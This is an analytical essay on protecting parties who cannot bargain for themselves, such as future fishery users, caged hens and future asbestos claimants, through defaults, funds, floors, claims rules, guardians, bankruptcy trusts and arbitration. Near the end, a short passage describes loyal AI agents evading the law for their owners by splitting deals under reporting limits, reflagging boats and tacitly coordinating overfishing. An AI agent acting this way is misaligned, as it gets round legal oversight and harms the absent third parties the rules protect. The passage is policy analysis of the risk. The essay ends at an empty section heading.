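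A lawmaker can write a conservation default without knowing any of the payoffs. The law only has to describe conservation in terms an inspector can check, such as days at sea or the mesh size of nets. But boat owners can comply with such rules and still take too many fish. Owners limited to 100 days at sea can buy bigger engines, and owners barred from catching cod can take the small fish that cod eat.

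A default also persists when it has stopped making sense. If a warming sea will kill the stock whatever anyone does, conservation costs the present users 20 and helps nobody. An advocate with authority to waive the default could then let them fish in return for a small payment. A waiver can help the future users even when the stock could be saved. If overfishing earned 130 instead of 110, the present users would gain 40 from it. They could pay 35 for a waiver and keep 95, and the future users would have 35 instead of fish worth 30.

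But someone who can sign a waiver can also be bribed to sign one. Permission to overfish is worth 20 to the present users, which is too little to compensate the future users but enough to tempt the person who runs the advocate. If that person takes 10 to change the advocate's instructions, the present users end up with 100 and the future users with nothing. One precaution is to make a waiver valid only after an independent fund has received at least 30 for the future users. A stricter one is to ban waivers, which removes the temptation but also the gains from an honest exchange.

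### Giving the absent something to spend

Future users would not need a default to gain from the talks if they could pay, and a law can give them the money. Suppose it takes 25 from the present users and puts it in a fund for the future users, while leaving everyone free to fish. The disagreement point is now (85, 25). Conservation still adds 10 to the total, and splitting that gain equally gives (90, 30). The fund pays all 25 back to the present users in return for conservation, so the payoffs are the same as under the default.

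A smaller levy buys less conservation. With 12 in the fund, the Nash solution is to spend it all on the even mix of conservation and overfishing, which costs the present users 10 and is worth 15 to the future users, giving payoffs of (100, 15). The future users never end up with less than the fund's starting amount, because their advocate can refuse to spend it. In the first example, they own 25 before negotiations begin, and bargaining adds only 5.

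*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests a version of this for markets where AI agents trade for their users. Each user would start with the same amount of a special currency, which would give everyone's agent equal purchasing and negotiating power. The agents would then bid for shared resources such as computing time. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought a fair auction should pass an *envy test*, meaning that afterwards nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

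In the fishery, the agents could bid for the right to choose the fishing policy. Suppose each side has 100 credits, and a credit is worth one unit to both because they can spend it on other things. The right is worth 20 to the present users and 30 to the future users, so the future users' advocate can buy it for 20. The future users then have the right and 80 credits, worth 110 to them, which they prefer to the present users' 100 credits. To the present users both bundles are worth 100, so they don't envy the future users either. The auction therefore passes the test, which covers only what the agents bid for, even though the present users still earn three times as much from the fish.

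Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid more cleverly, so equal money need not mean equal power. They also acknowledge that the scheme assumes everyone whose preferences should count takes part, and say that people without agents would need some additional mechanism. Their proposal is about users, and extending it to hens or future people would require deciding how many endowments to issue. A single endowment for all later generations would have to cover every fishery, forest and aquifer, while one for each future person might leave the living with almost no share of the currency.

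Unlike a default, a fund also gives the present users a reason to threaten the reef, since there is now money to extort.

### Setting a floor

A floor forbids any outcome that leaves the protected party below a certain level. Suppose the law guarantees the future users 15. The present users then choose the policy that is best for them among those that comply, which is to conserve half the time. This gives them 100 and the future users 15. They might conserve more if they valued the future users' welfare, but the law gives them no reason to. The future users therefore tend to get only the guaranteed minimum unless they have money. With a fund, they could pay the present users 12.5 for full conservation, which would leave the present users with 102.5 and the future users with 17.5.

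The floor has to cover what the present users do without an agreement as well as the agreements they sign. A law that cancelled every agreement worth less than 15 to the future users would change nothing, because the present users can overfish without one.

The effect of a floor also depends on whether it applies to the average or to every outcome. If the present users toss a coin once to choose between conserving and overfishing, the future users can expect 15 on average, but half the time they inherit an empty sea. A rule that guarantees them at least 15 however the coin lands would prohibit the toss. If conserving and overfishing were the only policies available, the present users would then have to conserve, and the future users would get 30.

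Officials can enforce a floor only if they know how much each policy will benefit the future users, and the present users have a reason to exaggerate that benefit. If the present users persuade the officials that full conservation is worth 40 to the future users when it is really worth 30, conserving 37.5% of the time appears to give the future users 15 but actually gives them 11.25, while the present users keep 102.5. Nobody can complain until the future users find fewer fish than the officials expected.

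### Moehler's minimum and the people it protects

A floor would be easier to defend if self-interested bargainers would accept it. Moehler (2010), in *The (Stabilized) Nash Bargaining Solution as a Principle of Distributive Justice*, argued that they would. His rule first brings each party up to a minimum standard of living that meets basic needs, then divides what remains by Nash's formula, which reflects bargaining power. If both parties start below the minimum and cooperation cannot lift them both to it, the ordinary Nash solution applies.

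A rule that guarantees people a minimum is meant to keep the peace. *Morals From Rationality Alone?* (Messina and Wiens, 2020) examines the version in Moehler's book *Minimal Morality* (2018), which covers conflicts that no shared moral convention can settle. The argument is that people who cannot meet their basic needs will take what they need by force, so stronger people should make sure that they have enough. Moehler borrows from Hobbes the assumption that even the weakest can kill the strongest. This assumption holds for a starving neighbour but not for a hen or for someone who will be born in 2150. The argument therefore does not cover the parties least able to secure a minimum for themselves.

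Messina and Wiens also doubt that it works for the neighbour. Let *V* be the total that two sides can share in peace, *d*ₛ and *d*ᵥ what the stronger and the weaker side would get from a fight, and *m* the minimum, which is more than *d*ᵥ. Nash's formula gives the weaker side

*N*ᵥ = ½(*V* − *d*ₛ + *d*ᵥ).

Moehler's rule credits the weaker side with the missing *m* − *d*ᵥ before the division. On Messina and Wiens's reading, the credit comes out of *V*, and the weaker side ends up with *N*ᵥ + (*m* − *d*ᵥ). The stronger side gets the rest of *V*. Subtracting *d*ₛ from that shows how much the stronger side gains by accepting the rule instead of fighting, and the answer simplifies to

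*N*ᵥ − *m*.

If the Nash solution leaves the weaker side short of the minimum, the stronger side would rather fight than grant that minimum. If the Nash solution already provides the minimum, the weaker side has no need to fight, and the stronger side has no reason to give more.

For example, suppose two sides can share 120 in peace, while a fight would leave the stronger with 60 and the weaker with nothing. The Nash solution is (90, 30). With a minimum of 15, Moehler's rule gives (75, 45), even though the weaker side's 30 was already above the minimum. In the fishery with a fund, where the present users can get 110 on their own, the Nash solution is (115, 5). With the same minimum, Moehler's rule gives (100, 20), and the present users refuse because 100 is less than 110.

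One could reply that granting the minimum makes later cooperation more productive, so the stronger side recovers what it gave up. Messina and Wiens answer that this is an extra assumption, and that a larger or smaller concession might raise output just as well. The assumption may hold for an employer whose workers are too hungry to work, but it cannot hold for boat owners who will die before the future users start fishing.

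Moehler also argues that rational people in Rawls's original position, behind the veil of ignorance, would choose his rule, and this argument does not depend on violence. It covers future users only if someone represents them there. Moehler says society also has to agree on what the minimum is and how to measure it, but the unborn cannot join that discussion. Above the minimum, shares still follow bargaining strength. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* classes his theory among those in which people's shares depend openly on their bargaining positions.

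A floor for future users therefore needs a basis other than the present users' self-interest. If a legislature imposes the 15 because it thinks future users are entitled to it, these objections do not apply, because the legislature does not need the boat owners to prefer it.

### Choosing the policy with the greatest welfare

Officials could also ignore bargaining and choose whichever policy produces the most welfare in total, as the utilitarian solution does with equal weights. Let *w* be the weight they give to a unit for future users, compared with a unit for present users. Conservation wins if

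90 + 30*w* > 110,

which requires *w* to be greater than ⅔.

A bargaining weight and a welfare weight both seem to make one party count for more, but a bargaining weight affects only how the parties share a gain. It changes nothing at (110, 0), because there is no gain to share. A welfare weight multiplies a party's payoff and applies to every possible policy, including those the present users would reject.

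The welfare rule protects future users either fully or not at all. With a weight of 0.66 they get 0, and with a weight of 0.67 they get 30. A small change in the weight can therefore matter a great deal, and discounting is an easy way to change it. If officials reduce the value of future benefits by 2% for each year of waiting, conservation loses once the benefits are 21 years away. At 4% it loses when they are 10 years away, and at 1% when they are 41 years away. There are sound reasons to discount money, for instance that later generations may be richer and need it less. Discounting their welfare just because it comes later is much more controversial, but it can be hard to tell from a single percentage which of the two an official is discounting.

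Officials can make the rule less abrupt by giving more weight to gains for people who have little, for example by adding up the square roots of the payoffs instead of the payoffs themselves. Even if they give future users only a fifth of the weight of present users, the best policy is then to conserve about 31% of the time, which gives present users about 104 and future users about 9. Under this version, the best policy never leaves anyone with nothing, because the first small gain to a person with nothing counts for so much.

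Under either version, officials need to know both sides' payoffs, and the boat owners are the main source of information about their own. If they claim that overfishing earns them 125, conservation appears to cost 35 and bring only 30, so officials using equal weights will let them overfish. The rule also offers no compensation, so if overfishing really did earn 125, the future users would get nothing even though the present users could easily afford to pay them.

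### Extra seats at the table

Reformers who want future people to have more influence often suggest giving them seats on a committee or in a parliament. In a negotiation, extra seats work as bargaining weights. Kalai proved that copying the original parties and applying the ordinary Nash solution to the copies produces exactly the weighted solutions.

For example, if three identical advocates represent the future users and one negotiator represents the present users, the parties maximise

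(present users' gain) × (future users' gain)³.

The future users therefore have a weight of ¾. If the fishery closes when they refuse a deal and nobody can pay, two seats out of eleven are enough for them to win full conservation. If the present users may fish freely, the future users would gain nothing even with a thousand seats.

Rules about who makes proposals can have the same effect as seats. Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, describe several models in which chance decides who makes each proposal and a rejected proposal may end the talks. As the risk of a breakdown becomes very small, each party's weight approaches its chance of making the proposal. A law could strengthen an advocate by letting it make three proposals out of four. Where there are several advocates, the law would also have to keep their seats separate, because three advocates who merged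 into one negotiator with a single turn would lose their advantage.

The right to propose is only a right to make offers that others can turn down, whereas a right to *decide* takes effect without their consent. If a lottery let the advocate choose the policy half the time, regardless of what the present users wanted, the expected payoffs would be (100, 15), the same as with the floor. If the seats vote instead of bargaining, a majority can impose conservation. If everyone voted for their own side, the future users would get nothing with five seats out of eleven and 30 with six. People who propose seats for future generations should therefore say whether the body votes or must agree unanimously, and what happens if it fails to agree.

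### Comparing a hen with a farmer

Adding up welfare requires a common unit, which the fishery example assumes. Nash's formula doesn't need one, because rescaling one party's payoffs doesn't change which outcome the formula selects. In a sum, doubling all the numbers for the future users has the same effect as doubling their weight, even though the numbers still describe the same preferences.

To compare gains and losses between people, officials often use money, perhaps with an adjustment because a given amount matters more to someone poor. Hens have no money, but researchers can measure how heavy a door a hen will push to reach a nest or a dust bath, which shows how much it wants one thing compared with another. This does not show how much the nest matters to the hen compared with how much income matters to a farmer. Even an AI model that could predict every choice a hen would ever make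 could not answer that question, because those choices show the hen's preferences without providing a scale for comparing them with the farmer's.

Suppose better cages for 10,000 hens would cost a farmer 20,000 a year, or 2 per hen. Officials who maximise total welfare have to decide whether a year in a better cage is worth more than 2 to each bird. Evidence about pain and behaviour can make some answers more reasonable than others, but whoever chooses the number also decides whether the hens get better cages. The Nash solution needs no such number because its result doesn't depend on the scale used to measure each party's welfare, but it gives nothing to the hens, which cannot bargain.

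### Dividing by claims

Courts that wind up a bankrupt business divide its money according to what each creditor is owed, regardless of who has the most leverage or would enjoy the money most. Suppose 90 is available, and one creditor claims 100 and the other 50. The *proportional rule* pays both the same fraction of their claims, 60%, so they get 60 and 30. *Equal awards* gives both the same amount, as long as nobody gets more than they claimed, so each gets 45.

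A third rule comes from the Talmud, the central collection of Jewish law and commentary. In its case of the contested garment, two claimants each concede the part they do not claim, then divide the disputed part equally. Here, the creditor who claims 50 concedes the other 40 to the creditor who claims 100, who concedes nothing. They split the remaining 50 equally, so the larger claimant receives 65 and the smaller receives 25.

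Another passage in the Talmud deals with claims of 100, 200 and 300 on one estate. If the estate is 100, the three claimants share it equally. If it is 200, they get 50, 75 and 75, and if it is 300, they get 50, 100 and 150. The first division looks like equal awards and the last looks proportional. According to Malkevitch's *The Talmudic Algorithm*, these answers puzzled religious scholars and mathematicians for many years. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler found the pattern, which is that any two claimants divide their combined award as they would divide a contested garment. When the estate is 200, for example, the first two claimants together get 125. The one with a claim of 100 concedes 25, and they split the other 100 equally, leaving them with 50 and 75.

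The fishery becomes a problem of this kind if the present users claim the 110 they are used to earning and the future users claim the 30 they would earn under conservation. The claims total 140, but only 120 is available. If both sides can pay, any of the divisions below can be reached by conserving the fishery and then having the future users pay the present users. The last two columns show how the future users' award changes if the present users manipulate their claims.

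| Rule | Present users | Future users | Future users' award if the present users claim 200 | Future users' award if the present users file ten claims of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 94.3 | 25.7 | 15.7 | 25.7 |
| Talmudic | 100 | 20 | 15 | 28.2 |
| Equal awards | 90 | 30 | 30 | 10.9 |

The proportional rule rewards people for exaggerating their claims. The Talmudic rule limits that reward, because claiming more than the whole 120 has no further effect. Under equal awards, the present users gain nothing by exaggerating, but they can gain a lot by splitting into more claimants, because every claimant is entitled to the same amount. An authority therefore has to know how large each claim should be if it uses the proportional rule, and who is behind each claim if it uses equal awards.

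A claim, like a null player's share under the egalitarian Shapley values, does not depend on contribution or power, so a party that can do nothing for the others may still have a large one. But as Malkevitch describes it, the method starts from claims that somebody has already verified. In a bankruptcy, creditors can support their claims with contracts and invoices, and each has a reason to challenge the others' claims. Future users and hens have no such documents.

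Somebody else therefore has to decide what the absent parties are owed, and this decision can matter more than the choice of formula. If a court holds that nobody has a right to overfish, the present users' claim falls from 110 to 90. The claims then add up to exactly 120, so nothing is in dispute, and all three rules give 90 to the present users and 30 to the future users. If the court instead holds that people who do not yet exist cannot have claims, the present users receive their full 110 and the future users get nothing.

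O'Neill, in *Networks of Rights in Conflict*, warns against this kind of ruling. He argues that people often assume rights can't truly conflict, so one of two opposing claims must be a mistake, and that this assumption leads to extreme outcomes in which some parties get nothing. A court that recognised both the owners' established livelihood and their successors' interest in the stock would have to compromise between them, and claims rules are a way to do that. O'Neill adds that most research has dealt with claims that are too large to satisfy together, as when someone promises heirs more than the whole estate. He studies a case where the conflict comes from the pattern of the rights instead.

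An AI advocate could help prepare a claim by gathering evidence about fish stocks and estimating what the stock will be worth, but it should not also certify the claim. Creditors keep one another honest by objecting, and if the advocate approved its own estimates, the boat owners would have nobody to object to. A more likely problem is that the certifiers depend on the fishing industry for their budget or data. That would be worse for the future users, who can neither notice it nor appeal.

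### Information, cost and evasion

The next table compares the rules for a fishery in which nobody can pay. The claims rule gives both sides the same fraction of what they claim, which produces the payoffs of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution when fishing requires consent. The third column shows how each rule responds to rising costs, assuming that overfishing earns the present users 130 and that they claim this amount.

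| Rule | Overfishing earns 110 | Overfishing earns 130 | What officials need to know | An easy way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation default | (90, 30) | (90, 30) | Whether the boats are conserving | Bribe whoever can waive it |
| Floor of 15 | (100, 15) | (110, 15) | What each policy brings future users | Overstate what a weak policy will bring |
| Equal welfare weights | (90, 30) | (130, 0) | Both sides' payoffs in a common unit | Overstate the cost of conserving |
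| Proportional claims | about (93, 25) | about (99, 23) | Both sides' payoffs and valid claims | Inflate the claim |

The default needs the least information and takes the least account of what the present users lose. They lose 20 from conservation in the second column and 40 in the third, and the default holds in both. It would still hold if a famine made the catch worth 500 to living people, when hardly anyone would want it to. The welfare rule gives way as soon as the loss from conservation exceeds the benefit, so it is the most responsive to good reasons for fishing and also to invented ones. Under the floor, the present users always lose half as much as they would under full conservation, because it requires half as much. The claims rule divides a loss between both sides, so the future users lose a little whenever the present users' prospects improve.

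Lawmakers can combine these rules. For example, conservation could be the default, with an exception when officials find that its cost is unusually high. To use the exception, the present users would have to pay 30 into the future users' fund. If overfishing earned 130, the present users would use the exception and keep 100, and the future users would lose nothing. If it earned 110, the present users would have no reason to apply, and exaggerating the cost of conservation would not help them, because they would still have to pay the 30. The officials would need a good estimate of what the fish are worth to the future users, but would not need to trust the owners' accounts.

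This works for the fishery because money can replace fish. It works less well for hens, which would have to rely on someone to spend a fund for them, possibly after the hens that suffered are dead. A default or floor set in physical terms, such as a minimum space per bird, suits them better. An inspector can measure a cage without deciding how much the space is worth to a hen, although the people who write the standard cannot avoid that question altogether.

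## Whether imposed rules hold when the powerful could undo them

A legislature that makes conservation the default in a fishery can also repeal that default. Boat owners can influence the legislature because they vote, employ people and give money to candidates, while future users do none of these things. Defaults, floors, welfare rules and claims rules are all open to the same objection, because a party with no leverage over the owners needs leverage over the legislature to keep the rule in place and has none. Putting the rule in a constitution doesn't solve the problem, since living people write and amend constitutions too.

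The objection is right that no rule can protect future users unless some living people want or need it, but those people don't have to be the boat owners. Conservation costs the owners 20, so they will spend up to 20 to remove a rule that requires it. The rule survives if removing it would cost them more than that, which depends on who else has a say and what the owners would lose along with the rule.

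The rule also has to last a long time. If the chance of repeal is 2% a year, a rule has about a 36% chance of lasting 50 years. At 0.5% a year, the chance is about 78%. Owners who fail to repeal the rule one year can try again the next, but if the stock collapses during a single lapse, future users may never get it back.

### Voters, late starts and outside enforcers

People can care too little about future users to make a sacrifice alone and still vote for a rule that makes everyone do so. Suppose 100 owners share the fishery equally. An owner who conserves alone loses 0.2 and leaves future users 0.3 better off, which is worthwhile only to someone who values a unit for future users at more than two-thirds of a unit of their own. An owner whose vote decides whether all 100 must conserve also loses 0.2, but brings future users 30. That is worthwhile to anyone who values a unit for them at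 more than 1/150 of their own. People without boats have even less to lose. (One vote rarely decides anything, and few people care 100 times as much about a benefit 100 times as large, so the real difference is probably smaller.)

Votes on farm animals partly fit this pattern. In 2018 about 63% of California's voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of eggs from caged hens and of pork and veal from tightly confined animals. Most eggs sold in the United States then came from caged hens, so many voters evidently wanted a rule they did not follow as shoppers. But Swiss voters rejected a ban on factory farming in 2022 by about the same margin. Pork producers fought the California law up to the US Supreme Court, lost in 2023, and have asked Congress to override it, as one would expect if the objection is right.

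Sometimes people can agree on a rule before they know whom it will bind. The owners of ten fisheries might agree to close any fishery whose stock falls below a certain level until the stock recovers, since none of them knows whose will fall first. This works for risks that the owners share, but it does little for future users or hens, because every owner knows they will never be in that position.

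Delaying a rule's start brings the owners a little closer to that kind of ignorance. A conservation law that begins in 30 years does not affect owners who will have retired by then, and younger owners who discount the future at 4% a year will count a loss of 20 as about 6. The delay makes the law easier to pass but does not help keep it in place, because when the date arrives, the owners of that time will know exactly whom it binds and will gain the full 20 from repeal. Requiring a two-thirds majority for repeal would help, though it would also make it harder to drop a rule that no longer protects anyone.

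Enforcement could also come from outside. A country that buys the fish might refuse imports from any fishery that abandons conservation. The owners gain 20 by overfishing, so repeal would leave them worse off if losing that market cost them 25. But they could offer the buyers up to 20 in discounts to keep importing. An outside enforcer is therefore reliable only if it values the fish, or its benefit from the ban, at more than 20.

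Lawmakers can make repeal less attractive by giving the owners something they would lose along with the rule. Suppose a law keeps foreign boats out only while the owners conserve, and this protection is worth 25 to them. They then get 90 + 25 = 115, more than the 110 they could earn without the law, so they would not gain from repealing all of it. The arrangement lasts only as long as they cannot separate the benefit from the duty, as with the owners who rescued one another at sea, because overfishing while still keeping foreign boats out would bring them 110 + 25 = 135.

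### A right that its guardian cannot sell

Even if nobody repeals a rule, the person who holds a right on someone else's behalf can give it away. Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguished three ways the law protects an entitlement, or legal right. Under a *property rule*, others can take the entitlement only by paying a price that the holder accepts. Under a *liability rule*, they can take it without the holder's consent by paying a price that a court or official sets. If the entitlement is *inalienable*, nobody may buy it, even from a willing seller.

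A property rule works well when the holder of a right bears the loss from giving it up, but a guardian bears none of that loss. Suppose the future users have a right to conservation, and their guardian values each unit they lose at *λ* units of the guardian's own money. They would lose 30 units without the right, so the guardian will give it up for any private payment above 30*λ*. The present users can pay up to 20, so they can bribe any guardian whose *λ* is below ⅔. If overfishing earned 130 instead of 110, they could pay up to 40, enough to bribe even a guardian who gave the future users' losses the same weight as the guardian's own gains.

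Under a liability rule, such as the exception that lets the present users overfish for a payment of 30, the guardian no longer sets the price. But the present users then have a reason to influence the valuation instead, and any figure below 20 would make overfishing profitable.

Making the right inalienable has the same effect as banning waivers. It removes any reason to bribe the guardian for a signature, but it also prevents honest exchanges. Calabresi and Melamed gave several reasons for forbidding sales, including harm to third parties and protecting people from their own bad decisions. The case for a ban is stronger with a guardian than with a competent adult, because any loss from a guardian's sale falls on someone else.

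A guardian can still ignore owners who break the law, and may take money to do so. A legislature can guard against this neglect by letting others, such as a diving club or a rival fleet, go to court when the guardian doesn't. But it cannot protect a right from the legislature itself in the same way, because the next legislature can change the definition.

### People who are not yet ill

American law has dealt for decades with people who will be harmed later and cannot yet speak for themselves. Manufacturers once put asbestos, a mineral fibre, into insulation and many other products. It causes diseases, including the cancer mesothelioma, that appear 10 to 45 years after exposure. A company facing lawsuits has limited money, and the people who are already ill want it now. They and the company can easily reach an agreement at the expense of people who don't yet know they will need the money.

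The U.S. Supreme Court case *Amchem Products, Inc. v. Windsor* (1997) concerned a settlement that twenty former asbestos manufacturers wanted with everyone who had been exposed to their products but had not yet sued, possibly millions of people. The manufacturers told lawyers for thousands of existing claimants that they would resist settling those cases without some protection against future ones. The lawyers then negotiated terms for the future claimants, who were not their clients.

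Existing claimants got separate settlements, one worth more than $200 million, while future claimants got a schedule of payments that would not rise with inflation. Under that schedule, a mesothelioma claim would normally bring between $20,000 and $200,000. Objectors to the deal said the average recovery in California was about $420,000. At 3% inflation, $200,000 would be worth about $82,000 after 30 years. The companies could withdraw after ten years, but nearly all the claimants were bound permanently.

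A trial judge had found these terms fair, but the Supreme Court held that a judge's opinion of a deal cannot replace proper representation in making it. People who are already ill want generous payments at once, while people who have only been exposed want a large fund that keeps up with inflation, and nobody in the talks represented the second group alone. The claimants' situations also differed too much for a single case. The Court recognized that lawyers who can only settle are weak bargainers because they "could not use the threat of litigation to press for a better offer".

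Two years later the Court rejected another settlement in *Ortiz v. Fibreboard* (1999; text on FindLaw). Future claimants, some not yet born, could not opt out of this one. They would share $1.535 billion, nearly all from insurers. Fibreboard, a timber company that had also made asbestos products, would contribute only $500,000 of its own money and keep a business worth about $235 million.

Some of the lawyers who negotiated for the future claimants had also settled 45,000 existing claims for higher than average amounts. Half of that money was due only if the global settlement succeeded or Fibreboard won a dispute with its insurers. These lawyers therefore had a strong reason to accept any global settlement that a court might approve, even if a better one was possible. The Court found no adequate evidence that $1.535 billion was the most the future claimants could have got, and it required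 separate representation for holders of present and future claims.

Some of the rejected terms could have helped the people who would fall ill. *Amchem*'s central idea was to make people with no impairment wait so that the money would go to the sick. According to *An Experiment in Law Reform*, most states with many asbestos cases later adopted this idea through legislation or court decisions.

### What a representative can do

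A company can still get lasting protection from asbestos lawsuits through bankruptcy. Under section 524(g), which Congress added to the US Bankruptcy Code in 1994, a court can direct all present and future claims to a trust that the company funds and bar lawsuits against the company. *Asbestos and Mass Tort Claims* (Law Journal Newsletters, 2004) explains that the court must first appoint a legal representative for future claimants. The trust must also pay similar present and future claims in substantially the same way, according to a commentary on JD Supra, a site where law firms publish.

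The future claimants have leverage here because the company needs protection from them. Without the court's order, each of them can sue when they fall ill, and few investors want to put money into a company that faces decades of lawsuits. Congress made that order conditional on terms for these absent people, as a fishery law might keep foreign boats out only while local boats conserve the fish. Hens and the future users of an unregulated fishery have no right to sue that they could give up, so a law would first have to create one.

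Even so, present claimants have more power. At least 75% of those who vote must approve the plan, and future claimants have no vote. *Mass Torts and Environmental Trusts* explains that the statute refers to what future claimants have as "demands" rather than "claims", because they have no claim at the time of the bankruptcy. Their representative can negotiate over the plan and object to it in court, but the bankrupt company usually proposes the representative, which gives it a chance to pick somebody easy to deal with.

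Once a trust is running, the representative's consent matters more. RAND, a research organisation that studied the 26 largest active trusts in 2010, reports that trustees need it to change the payment procedures or the *payment percentage*, the fraction of a claim's assessed value that the trust pays. But they also need the consent of a committee for present claimants. If claims arrive faster than expected, the percentage has to fall or the money will run out, and a veto over the cut helps the people collecting at the old rate. A trust could protect later claimants better by making the cut automatic whenever claims exceed the forecast.

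Brown (2011) argues that present claimants' power over who qualifies, how much they get and who governs the trusts has undermined the equal treatment the law was meant to secure. In RAND's figures on the trusts' officers, seven of the nine organisations that appeared most often at the 26 trusts were law firms representing claimants on these committees, and one of those firms sat at 15 trusts. A representative of future claimants therefore often faces highly experienced people whose clients can replace them. Courts sometimes insist on more separation. One ruling listed in ABI's *§ 524(g)* required a separate representative for the Italian company in the Imerys talc bankruptcy, because its products had reached a different group of people.

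### How later claimants fared at the Manville Trust

These trusts followed the model of the one set up for Johns-Manville, by far the largest American producer of asbestos. The Manville trust began work in 1988 with about $2.05 billion. Experts had told the bankruptcy court to expect 83,000 to 100,000 claims by 2049, according to Senate testimony by the trust's general counsel (Austern 2002). By the end of 2001, the trust had received 538,699 claims.

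At first the trust paid claims in full and in order of arrival. Anyone who doubted that the money would last had a reason to claim quickly, which made it run out sooner. The trust was short of funds within two years, and made two large cuts to its payments. Lederer (2005), writing as the trust's chief financial officer, gives the figures in *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act*. The last column shows the effect of the cuts on a mesothelioma claim at the trust's standard value.

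| When the rule applied | Payment percentage | Payment for mesothelioma |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, in 1988 | 100% | The full settlement value |
| Claims from 1995 to about October 2000 | 10% | $20,000 of $200,000 |
| Later claims under the same schedule | 5% | $10,000 of $200,000 |
| Claims under the 2002 schedule | 5% | $17,500 of $350,000 |

The 2002 schedule raised the value of mesothelioma claims and made some other cancers and milder illnesses harder to claim for, so the most seriously ill recovered much of what the second cut had cost them. Mesothelioma Hope's *Johns Manville*, a page aimed at potential claimants, lists the current percentage as 5.1%, or $17,850 for mesothelioma, which is less than people received in the late 1990s even before adjusting for inflation.

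A trust that underestimates the number of claims pays early claimants too much and leaves too little for later ones. Suppose a trust has 100 and expects 100 claims worth 2 each, so it pays 50% of each claim. After 60 claims it has 40 left. If another 160 claims are coming instead of 40, it can pay each of them only 12.5%. If it had known the true number from the start, it could have paid everyone about 23%. A trust can pay early claimants extra later if its initial rate was too low, but it cannot recover the money if the rate was too high.

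Someone acting only for future claimants would therefore have pressed for a pessimistic forecast, such as the high figure in a 1983 study. Lederer recalls that the study projected about 45,000 claims, but that the total could exceed 600,000 if people with only slight changes on their X-rays also filed. Planning for the higher number would have meant paying less to people who were already dying while the trust waited to see how many others filed.

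Later claimants do not always lose. The Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust (2013) cut its payment percentage from 9.4% to 6.5%, but its *Payment Percentage Adjustment* (2015) raised the figure to 7.7%. Both times, the trustees consulted the future claimants' representative and reconsidered how many claims were still to come. Such regular reviews seem to matter at least as much as a seat in the original negotiation.

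### Arbitration in place of strikes

Many American states forbid police officers and firefighters from striking because a strike would endanger the public. Some of these states instead let an outside arbitrator set pay when a union and a public employer cannot agree. This gives the union leverage without a strike, since an employer that refuses its offer risks a worse settlement in arbitration.

The expected award becomes the disagreement point. Suppose both sides expect an arbitrator to award a 4% raise, and arbitration would cost each the equivalent of half a percentage point. The union will accept anything above 3.5% and the employer anything below 4.5%, and the Nash solution is 4%. The arbitrator thus influences pay even in negotiations that never reach arbitration.

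In *conventional arbitration*, the arbitrator can award any raise. If the parties think arbitrators tend to split the difference, each has a reason to make an extreme demand and refuse to compromise. *Final-offer arbitration* is meant to prevent this by making the arbitrator choose one side's last offer without changing it. If the employer offers 2%, the union asks for 8% and the arbitrator thinks 4% is fair, the employer wins because its offer is closer. The union would have won by asking for 5.9%.

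The two offers still don't meet in the middle. Let *e* be the employer's offer, *u* the union's and *m* the point halfway between them. Neither side knows exactly what the arbitrator thinks is fair. Let *F*(*m*) be the probability that the arbitrator's figure is below *m*, in which case the employer wins, and let *f*(*m*) measure how likely a figure very close to *m* is. If the union asks for slightly more, it gains when it wins, but it also moves the halfway point up and wins less often. The employer faces the same choice in reverse. Each side's best offer balances the two effects:

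1 − *F*(*m*) = ½*f*(*m*)(*u* − *e*) and *F*(*m*) = ½*f*(*m*)(*u* − *e*).

Each side therefore wins half the time, and the gap between their offers is 1/*f*(*m*). If both sides expect the arbitrator's figure to follow a bell curve around 4% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the gap is about 2.5 points, so the offers are roughly 2.75% and 5.25%. A side that dislikes risk will make a more moderate offer, so it will win more often but gain less when it wins.

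*Models of Arbitrator Behavior* (Orley Ashenfelter and David Bloom, 1984) examined arbitration between New Jersey police unions and their employers. The unions won about two-thirds of final-offer cases. Arbitrators seemed to apply much the same standards as in conventional cases, which suggests that the unions won so often because they asked for less.

The measured effect of arbitration on pay is modest. Peter Feuille and John Delaney (1986) studied police salaries in American cities from 1971 to 1981 and found that salaries were higher where arbitration was available, but using it made no further difference. This would be expected if the likely award shapes every negotiation. Thomas Kochan and colleagues (2010) studied New York's arbitration law over three decades and states across the country in the 1990s. Awards in New York matched the raises that other unions negotiated voluntarily, and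 wages in states with arbitration did not grow significantly faster than elsewhere. New York's police and firefighters also stopped striking.

Arbitration therefore seems to have replaced the strike without giving either side a windfall. But these workers were never as powerless as hens, because an employer who won a case still had to rely on disappointed officers. In *Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance*, Alexandre Mas (2006) found that New Jersey police solved about 12% more crimes per resident in the months after they won a final-offer case than after they lost one.

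The political strength of police and firefighters' unions also helped protect their right to arbitration. In 2011 Wisconsin took away most public employees' right to arbitration and nearly all their bargaining rights, but exempted police and firefighters. Union strength did not fully protect arbitration in New Jersey, which capped most police and fire awards at 2% a year from 2011 until the end of 2017.

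Two further features of labor arbitration would be hard to copy for hens or future people. Arbitrators usually compare a group's pay with that of similar workers, many of whom won theirs through bargaining. An arbitrator deciding how much space a hen should get would mostly have other caged hens for comparison. Unions and employers also usually choose the arbitrator together, so an arbitrator who wants more work has to stay acceptable to both. If farmers kept returning to arbitration while each group of hens appeared only once, an arbitrator would have more reason to please the farmers. A permanent advocate for the hens with an equal say in choosing arbitrators could correct this.

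### Binding AI agents by law

A law that binds boat owners also covers what their AI agents do for them. It constrains agents most when they need something from the state. For example, two fishing companies that trade quotas want courts to enforce the contract. A legislature could refuse enforcement unless a representative of future users had approved the trade, much as section 524(g) protects a company only if it has provided for future claimants. Overfishing requires no contract, so the law would have to forbid it directly.

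A loyal agent will look for gaps in the law. If it must report deals above a certain size, it can split a large deal into small ones. It can also register boats under another country's flag, as some fishing companies do. If the law forbids owners to agree to overfish, each owner's agent can predict that the others will overfish and do the same without an agreement. Human lawyers already do most of this, but agents can do it cheaply for every owner at once. A law that limits the total catch is harder to avoid than one that regulates particular deals.

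### Binding them through the platforms where they trade

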